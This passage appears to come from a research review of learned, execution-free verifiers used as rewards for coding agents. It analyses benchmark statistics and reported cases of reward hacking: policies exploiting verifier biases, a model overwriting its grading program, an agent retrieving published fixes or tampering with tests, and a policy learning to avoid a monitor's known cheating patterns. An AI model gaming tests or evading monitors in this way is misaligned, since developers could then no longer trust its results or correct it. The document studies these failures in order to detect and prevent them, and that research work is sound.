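Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than this, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference. The standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the number of tasks that only one of the two models solves. Zeng and colleagues do not report that number. If it was 75, or 15% of the benchmark, the standard error would be 8.7 tasks, or 1.7 points, and the 95% interval for Dockerless compared with tests would run from 3.8 points worse to 3.0 points better.

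Training with test-based rewards raised the score on this benchmark by only 1.8 points, so the result is consistent both with Dockerless being as good a reward as tests and with Dockerless having taught the policy nothing.

Combining all three benchmarks reduces the noise, but not enough to show that either reward improved the model. On the same assumption of 15%, the standard error over 1,531 tasks is about 15 tasks. The 10-task gap between Dockerless and tests and the 13-task gain from Dockerless could both easily be due to chance, and even the 23-task gain from tests is only one and a half standard errors. In the imitation stage, selecting rollouts by score rather than at random gained 46 tasks, or about three standard errors. The evidence that Dockerless can choose good examples is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it works as a reward.

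Showing that Dockerless keeps at least half of a 1.8-point gain would take about 7,000 tasks, 14 times as many as SWE-bench Verified has. It would be easier to train for longer and compare larger gains. If training with tests raised the score by ten points and training with the verifier came within three points of that, the comparison would be informative even with 500 tasks.

The CodeScaler runs come closer to this, because tests improved the 8B model by 12 points. If training with the verifier had improved the model little, it would have finished far behind the model trained with tests, as the SkyworkRM model did. The runs are therefore evidence that a verifier can do about as well as tests on short programs. The hybrid reward's lead of 15 tasks on SWE-bench Verified is about 1.7 standard errors under the same assumption, so the case for it depends on its also leading on the four other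 benchmarks.

All these intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Training is also partly random, so a second run with the same reward would produce a somewhat different policy. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much of a one- or two-point difference would remain if training were repeated.

### Conditions the runs share

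The three groups that compared a verifier with tests trained fairly small models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters or, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 3 billion active parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model has no test-based run to compare with. Larger models may make subtler mistakes, and Li's study of stronger agents gives some reason to expect verifiers to accept more of those mistakes.

The amount of training varies widely. If the batch sizes count tasks, Zeng and colleagues trained on about 26,000 rollouts and Zhu and colleagues on about 256,000 in a standard run. Wei and colleagues used about 819,000. Zeng and colleagues' run is the shortest, but it is the closest to the use Ugare and Chandra have in mind, with a verifier, Dockerless, that searches the repository and has the reference patch. The policy changed so little during this run that Dockerless never had to judge rollouts very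 different from those at the start.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) finds that learned verifiers that predict the outcome of unfinished rollouts can be sensitive to a change of policy or agent program.

The verifiers were often trained on test results from the same collections of tasks as the policy. This was the case for CodeScaler on DeepCoder and partly for SWE-RM, whose examples included tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench. Dockerless had the clearest separation, with verifier examples from SWE-Gym and Multi-SWE-RL and a policy trained on SWE-Rebench-v2. The only training tasks without prepared tests were those in the text-similarity run and the 20,000 extra problems for CodeScaler.

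All four groups scored the finished policies by running tests. This is reasonable, but a small difference in test scores may not show which model is better. If 15% of the 310 passing patches from the Dockerless policy were wrong, and 17% of the 312 from the test-trained policy, the Dockerless policy would have solved about four or five more tasks correctly. Yu and colleagues found error rates of about that size among passing patches from other agents. Test scores could also favor Dockerless. It sees the reference patch, so it may teach a policy to follow the developers' choices closely, which helps with tests that accept only one implementation without improving the code. A blind review by programmers of patches from both policies would show whether the test scores had favored either one.

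## When training exploits the verifier's mistakes, and what limits it

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of patches stops being a good guide once the policy learns to write the kinds of wrong patch that the verifier tends to accept. This is *reward hacking*, in which the policy earns reward through the verifier's mistakes instead of by solving the task. The policy doesn't need to see the verifier's code or prompt to do this. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that repeated rewards are enough, because training makes the policy produce more of whatever the verifier has rewarded.

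### How a rare exploit pays

Suppose a verifier has false positive and false negative rates of 7%, and 30% of the policy's honest attempts (those that try to solve the task) are correct. An honest attempt then earns an average reward of

0.30 × 0.93 + 0.70 × 0.07 = 0.33

Suppose also that the verifier accepts one recognisable kind of wrong patch 40% of the time. These patches never solve the task but get an average reward of 0.40, so GRPO tends to make them more common. If only one attempt in 1,000 is of this kind at first, the verifier's overall accuracy is 0.999 × 93% + 0.001 × 60%, or 92.97%, which rounds to the same 93% that an evaluation would show without the exploit.

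Correct patches earn 0.93 on average, far more than the exploit's 0.40, but the policy can't produce them at will and can only shift between trying to solve the task and using the exploit. If a share p of honest attempts is correct, honest attempts earn 0.07 + 0.86p on average, which exceeds 0.40 once p is above 38%. A policy that improves quickly could therefore come to earn more from honest attempts than from this exploit, but not more than from an exploit that the verifier accepts over 93% of the time.

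The average also hides differences between tasks. The policy might solve half of its tasks 60% of the time and the other half never. Honest attempts would then earn 0.59 on the first half, more than the exploit earns. On the second half they would earn 0.07, and the exploit would earn nearly six times as much. Because GRPO compares rollouts on the same task, it would discourage the exploit on the solvable tasks and encourage it on the others. If the policy can tell the two kinds of task apart, it may learn to use the exploit only on those it can't solve, and getting better at the solvable tasks would not change that.

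This arithmetic treats the exploit as a separate option, but in a language model it shares parameters with everything else the policy does. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the effect of this sharing (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response, and smooth training without sampling noise. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let g, h and n be the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely. The share q grows if

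(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours the exploit over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so it contributes more to the exploit's growth as the exploit becomes more common. When the exploit is rare, the second term is small, and the first usually determines whether the exploit spreads. A rare exploit can therefore fade if learning to write correct code pushes the policy away from it.

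In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, the effect of training depended on what share of the responses the verifier accepted at the start were wrong. When 10% were wrong, training improved correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The verifier's reward rose in all three cases.

### When training stalls and when it collapses

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied exploitable errors by deliberately corrupting an exact checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. With the exact checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

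One corrupted checker also accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the policies started with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly every reward was 1 and learning stalled. When the word suggested program code, the policies wrote code and invented its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for the first word and 0.6% for the second, compared with 85.6% for the exact checker.

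To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker to measure whether responses containing a trigger tended to be better or worse than average. They then repeated the OLMo experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while phrases associated with correct answers spread and led to a plateau. Rarer phrases associated with wrong answers became less frequent and did no harm, which is consistent with the formula of Moya and colleagues. Every phrase they considered appeared in 5% to 15% of the responses before training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to an exploit that starts at one in 1,000.

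Another corrupted checker accepted answers close to the right one. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and training stalled. Egashira and colleagues then made the checker stricter by having it accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false positive rate, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided errors apparently taught them to give answers that were too high or too low. A verifier with fewer mistakes can therefore be worse to train on.

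On repository tasks, where a policy's honest accuracy may stay near 30%, an exploit that works 40% of the time could keep earning more reward than honest attempts. Gupta and Joshi report that their policies did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, but honest accuracy on their sums can rise well above 50%, at which point honest attempts earn more reward than the trigger.

### Learned verifiers that policies have fooled

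The problem is older than coding agents. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far a policy can be trained against a learned reward model before performance on the true objective starts to fall, according to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots. This decline became known as reward-model over-optimisation, and later work has found the same pattern with other kinds of verifier.

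*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared two ways of checking answers to mathematics problems. Rule-based verifiers match the final answer with a reference. They rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, by Gupta and Joshi's account, but at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Verifiers based on language models were more accurate on a fixed dataset. During training, however, the policy learned to fool one fine-tuned to check answers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o independently regraded responses to 1,000 training questions. The verifier's reward diverged from GPT-4o's at around step 450, while the rule-based reward stayed stable. Most of the exploits were single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text.

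The same study found that simple patterns misled verifiers that write out their reasoning before a verdict in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that classify an answer directly were robust to them. This raises concern about Ugare and Chandra's verifier, which writes a long argument before its verdict. But direct scoring is not reliable protection either, since the training run with the general-purpose reward model SkyworkRM collapsed.

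Gupta and Joshi's survey describes several more cases. In one, a judge could be fooled by stock phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and 94% of the policy's outputs became such phrases. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. A third study deliberately gave judges eight biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps but never exploited the other two.

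Crude tricks like these should be harder to use on code. A parser can reject a response that isn't a program, as Zhu and colleagues' does, and a verifier that compares a patch with the reference patch is unlikely to accept an empty one. Exploits against verifiers that read code are more likely to look like code. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of general-purpose agents, a policy learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging them. Adding a style check stopped the exploit.

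*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a case closer to execution-free rewards. The team trained policies to build web pages, using judges that scored screenshots, in some cases together with the source code. The policies learned to raise their scores by writing ever longer style sheets and scripts. A third judge scored recordings of a program clicking and typing on the page in a real browser. The policy trained on this judge's scores did better on held-out tasks, and its code did not keep growing. Zhu and colleagues' verifier also tends to give longer programs higher scores, so training with it could lead to the same growth in code length.

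### How much a better verifier helps

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with a weak and a strong verifier. The tasks were open-ended questions in medicine and science, with rubric scores as the reward. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 76% to 83% of items, while the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

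Every 25 steps, they looked at the items for which the policy had newly earned credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Gupta and Joshi cite another study that found a similar divide. Policies trained with judges at most 81% accurate ended up worse than they started, while those trained with judges at least 92% accurate improved.

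These results are the best support for the view that 93% is enough, though neither study involved repository patches. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but they were of the same kinds, such as crediting an item when the answer met only half of it. A policy that searched harder might still find them.

A better verifier also can't fix a poor rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that even after training with the strong verifier, judges who did not use the rubric preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. Code rubrics could have the same weakness if they mostly list what a patch must contain.

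### Tests are open to exploits too

Rewards based on running tests can be exploited too, not just those based on reading the code. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that, on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Policies can also cheat without finding a gap in the tests. In another study, the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it, and it ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

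The Qwen team studied such behaviour in their model Qwen-Turbo on repository tasks. They had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut network access for tasks that did not need it, but the policy still retrieved some form of the finished solution in 4.3% of rollouts. These rollouts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all rollouts. Rollouts in which the policy tampered with the test program passed only 41% of the time. The policy may tamper mainly on hard tasks, so this lower pass rate doesn't prove that tampering is useless.

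The team then trained the model with a monitor that checked the full log of each rollout, including commands, network access and edited files. If the log matched a known pattern of cheating, the model received a penalty. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examined a sample of new rollouts and added recurring tricks to the list of known patterns. The table gives the average results on three versions of SWE-bench, as percentages of attempts. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

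| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without triggering the monitor ("clean") | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed the tests but triggered the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passed the tests | 68.79 | 61.09 |

The model trained without a monitor scored almost eight points higher on tests alone. The model trained with the monitor comes out ahead when the monitor's flags are taken into account, but the same monitor also supplied the penalties during training. That model had learned to avoid the patterns on the monitor's list, and any trick missing from the list counts as clean. The monitor may also have flagged some sound solutions because the model happened to look at the wrong page. An independent review of the clean solutions from both models would give a fairer comparison.

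An execution-free verifier would not have caught the trick that earned the most reward, copying the developers' published fix. The copied patch is correct, so a verifier that compares it with the reference patch should accept it, even though the policy has learned to look up answers. Only inspecting the log or denying the policy access to the solution can prevent this.

Tests and readers differ more in how many tasks an exploit works on. A gap in one task's tests, like those in Zhang's MBPP experiment, usually helps only on that task, whereas a reader's bias toward long programs could be exploited on every task. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) provides some evidence that this matters. Hacking increased with how widely the verifier accepted the same error across prompts, and the effect disappeared when every prompt had its own copy of the model. The direction of the change also depended on the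 size of the training steps.

Tampering with the test program also works on many tasks, but developers can prevent much of it by running the tests in a fresh copy of the environment that the policy can't modify. Execution-free verifiers avoid this problem because they have no test program, but if the language model judging the code favors a certain style, developers have no equally simple fix.

### Whether hacking spreads to other behaviour

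*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that reward hacking changes how a model behaves outside the training tasks, which would make it a more serious problem. *Wrong the Same Way* summarises the result as hacking that generalises into broader misalignment, meaning that the model acts against its developers' wishes in situations unrelated to the original exploit.

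It is an open question whether exploiting an execution-free verifier would have this effect. A policy's training data presumably describes overwriting a test program as cheating, but a policy that writes slightly longer functions because the verifier scores them higher may not be learning anything about cheating. Writing longer functions therefore seems less likely to lead to other misbehaviour, though it would also be harder to notice. An experiment could train two copies of a model, one on each kind of exploit, and compare their behaviour on unrelated tasks.

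Hacking can also come from the data a model is trained on before reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first imitated worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that skipped the imitation stage also learned to hack. When a verifier selects rollouts to imitate, as Dockerless did in its first stage, accepting a few exploits could make the policy more likely to hack later.

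### Averaging judgements and hiding comments

Zeng and colleagues average several judgements of each patch. Combining judgements works well if their mistakes are independent. For example, a majority vote of three judgements, each with a 7% error rate, is wrong only 1.4% of the time. But averaging doesn't change a patch's expected score. If it is 0.40 with one judgement, it is still 0.40 with the average of a hundred, though the score varies less.

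A majority vote doesn't always lower the exploit's acceptance rate. With three independent judgements, the rate falls from 40% to 35%, so the exploit still earns more than honest attempts, which would average 0.31 under the same vote. If the verifier accepted the exploit 60% of the time, the vote would raise the rate to 65%. If the verifier instead accepts the same 40% of exploit patches every time and always rejects the rest, voting has no effect.

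Using different models as judges should help more, but their mistakes overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones would. Moya and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

Hiding the policy's commentary from the verifier, as Zhu and colleagues do, removes one way to mislead it, and developers could also strip comments from the code. But the web-page policies gained from the length of the code itself, which would remain in the verifier's input.

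Gupta and Joshi describe a way to measure how much such surface features matter. For one policy trained with rewards from a model that scored its reasoning steps, rephrasing the responses removed 43% of the gain in reward. The equivalent for code would be to rename variables, reformat the program and score it again, since a correct program should keep its score.

Hiding the log also hides the evidence that the Qwen team's monitor uses to find cheating. One solution is to use two models. The first reads only the patch and assigns the reward, and the second reads the log and can only lower that reward. Reassuring comments in the log could then at most help the policy avoid a penalty.

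### Retraining the verifier

Another safeguard is to collect the policy's latest rollouts, label them correctly and train the verifier on them. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers searched for short texts that a judge wrongly accepted and trained the judge to reject them. During the policy's training, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. But a new search found texts that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

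Retraining protects the easier tasks first. In the 30% example, an exploit at the upper end of that range would no longer beat honest attempts, which receive an average reward of 0.33. But on tasks that the policy never solves, honest attempts average only 0.07, so even an exploit that works 9% of the time does slightly better.

Retraining the verifier also depends on correct labels. If the labels come from tests, retraining can't remove an exploit that passes those tests, and it again requires working environments to run them. If the labels come from a stronger model, the verifier learns to miss the errors that model misses.

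### Running tests on a sample

Rewards alone aren't enough to detect an exploit. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a situation in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, training produces the same rewards, updates and probabilities, so a program that monitors only these can't tell the two situations apart. It would need information from outside the verifier to find the accepted errors.

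The most direct source is to run tests on some of the accepted patches. If an exploit makes up 1% of acceptances, the chance that a random sample of 500 contains at least one case is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

An audit is less likely to sample a much rarer exploit. In the earlier example, one attempt in 1,000 used the exploit and the verifier accepted 40% of those, so exploits made up about 0.12% of acceptances. A sample of 500 acceptances would have a 46% chance of containing at least one. Once one attempt in 100 used the exploit, the chance would be 99.8%. Regular audits are therefore likely to sample a growing exploit before it becomes dominant, unless it spreads very quickly.

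An audit can sample an exploit without anyone noticing it. In the same example, about 15% of accepted patches are wrong for ordinary reasons, so 500 audited patches would include roughly 75 ordinary failures and perhaps five exploits. Someone would have to read the failures and notice that five of them share a fault. The number of failures alone would be little help, because it varies by about eight from one sample to the next. An exploit would have to reach around 5% of acceptances before the rise between two audits clearly stood out from this variation.

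The audit also depends on the tests catching the exploit. If they catch half of the cases, the chance that a sample of 500 reveals at least one falls from 99.3% to 92%. If the exploit passes every test, the audit finds nothing. This could easily happen with a verifier trained on test results, since it may have learned the tests' gaps.

Audits of this kind also need a working environment, which is missing from the repositories where execution-free training matters most. Developers could audit the policy on repositories that can be built and assume that the exploit would appear there too. That assumption is reasonable for a trick of style, but less so if the exploit works because the unbuildable repositories lack something, such as tests that the verifier could read or the source code of a library.

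Egashira and colleagues tried replacing their corrupted checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Doing this every tenth step prevented most of the stalling, but they had to do it every second step to prevent collapse. In most cases the policies kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Moya and colleagues used audits to correct the training updates. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace a sequence of digits, with a verifier that checked only the last two. The model was first trained to imitate a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and pushed the model away from the wrong ones, 95.2% of its answers were correct. This is encouraging, but the task had one simple exploit and the audits were always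 right. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers also requires far more checking than auditing an occasional sample of 500 in a long run.

When there is no environment to run tests in, a second verifier can replace them. *No Free Checker* recommends scoring rollouts with both the training verifier and a panel that the policy has never trained against. If only the training verifier's score rises, the policy has probably learned to satisfy that verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel this way. But if all the judges share a weakness, both scores will rise. Having programmers read a sample of the accepted patches would be slower but more independent.

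*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains a policy against seven deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scores every rollout. Exact scoring is possible because the paper's tasks have exact rules. Repository repair has no such rules, so an audit there can only compare one imperfect judgement with another.

### How long a fixed verifier can last

The Qwen team conclude from their experiments that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". They argue that any verifier only approximates what people want, and that training widens the gap between the two. A verifier may also stop distinguishing good solutions from better ones once the policy satisfies it. They therefore say developers must keep updating the verifier as the policy improves.

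If that is right, it is a serious objection to using Ugare and Chandra's verifier as it stands, because the verifier is an existing model with a fixed prompt. The run without a monitor supports the objection. The policy kept passing the tests, but its rate of clean solutions fell sharply late in training, so at least one fixed reward failed as the policy learned to exploit it.

But the claim is about updating the monitor, and the experiment only compares an updated monitor with no monitor. A third run, with the original monitor left unchanged, would show whether the updates mattered. If most of the cheating followed patterns on the original list, a fixed monitor might have done nearly as well. The team also cites Rice's theorem in support, but the theorem doesn't imply that a verifier gets worse as the policy gets better.

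The claim does not always hold. In the 40% example, the exploit's advantage shrinks as the policy improves, because genuine attempts receive more reward. A proof checker with a complete specification also stays reliable no matter how capable the policy becomes, although complete specifications are rare.

For verifiers based on language models, there is better evidence that they make more mistakes when the policy is stronger. Li found that simple judges accept more failed patches from more capable agents. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without access to a reference answer, rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong generator's. Giving the verifier a reference patch may reduce this effect, but nobody has measured by how much over a long training run.

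The published training runs give little evidence of how long a policy would take to exploit a fixed reader. Zeng and colleagues trained with Dockerless for only 50 steps. In the studies above, policies took between about 50 and 480 steps to exploit a weakness, although step sizes differ between studies. A run that hasn't collapsed after 50 steps is therefore weak evidence of safety. Zhu and colleagues' longer run is more reassuring because their policy was still improving on test-scored problems at 650 steps, but that policy wrote short programs, which were easier to judge.

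The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because the Qwen team's monitor also stays fixed during each stretch of training and changes only after a review. Developers who use a fixed reader could do the same by stopping every 50 steps or so, auditing a sample of accepted patches and replacing the reader if they find an exploit. The remaining disagreement is over how long each stretch can be. Settling that for repository patches would take a run of several hundred steps with regular audits.
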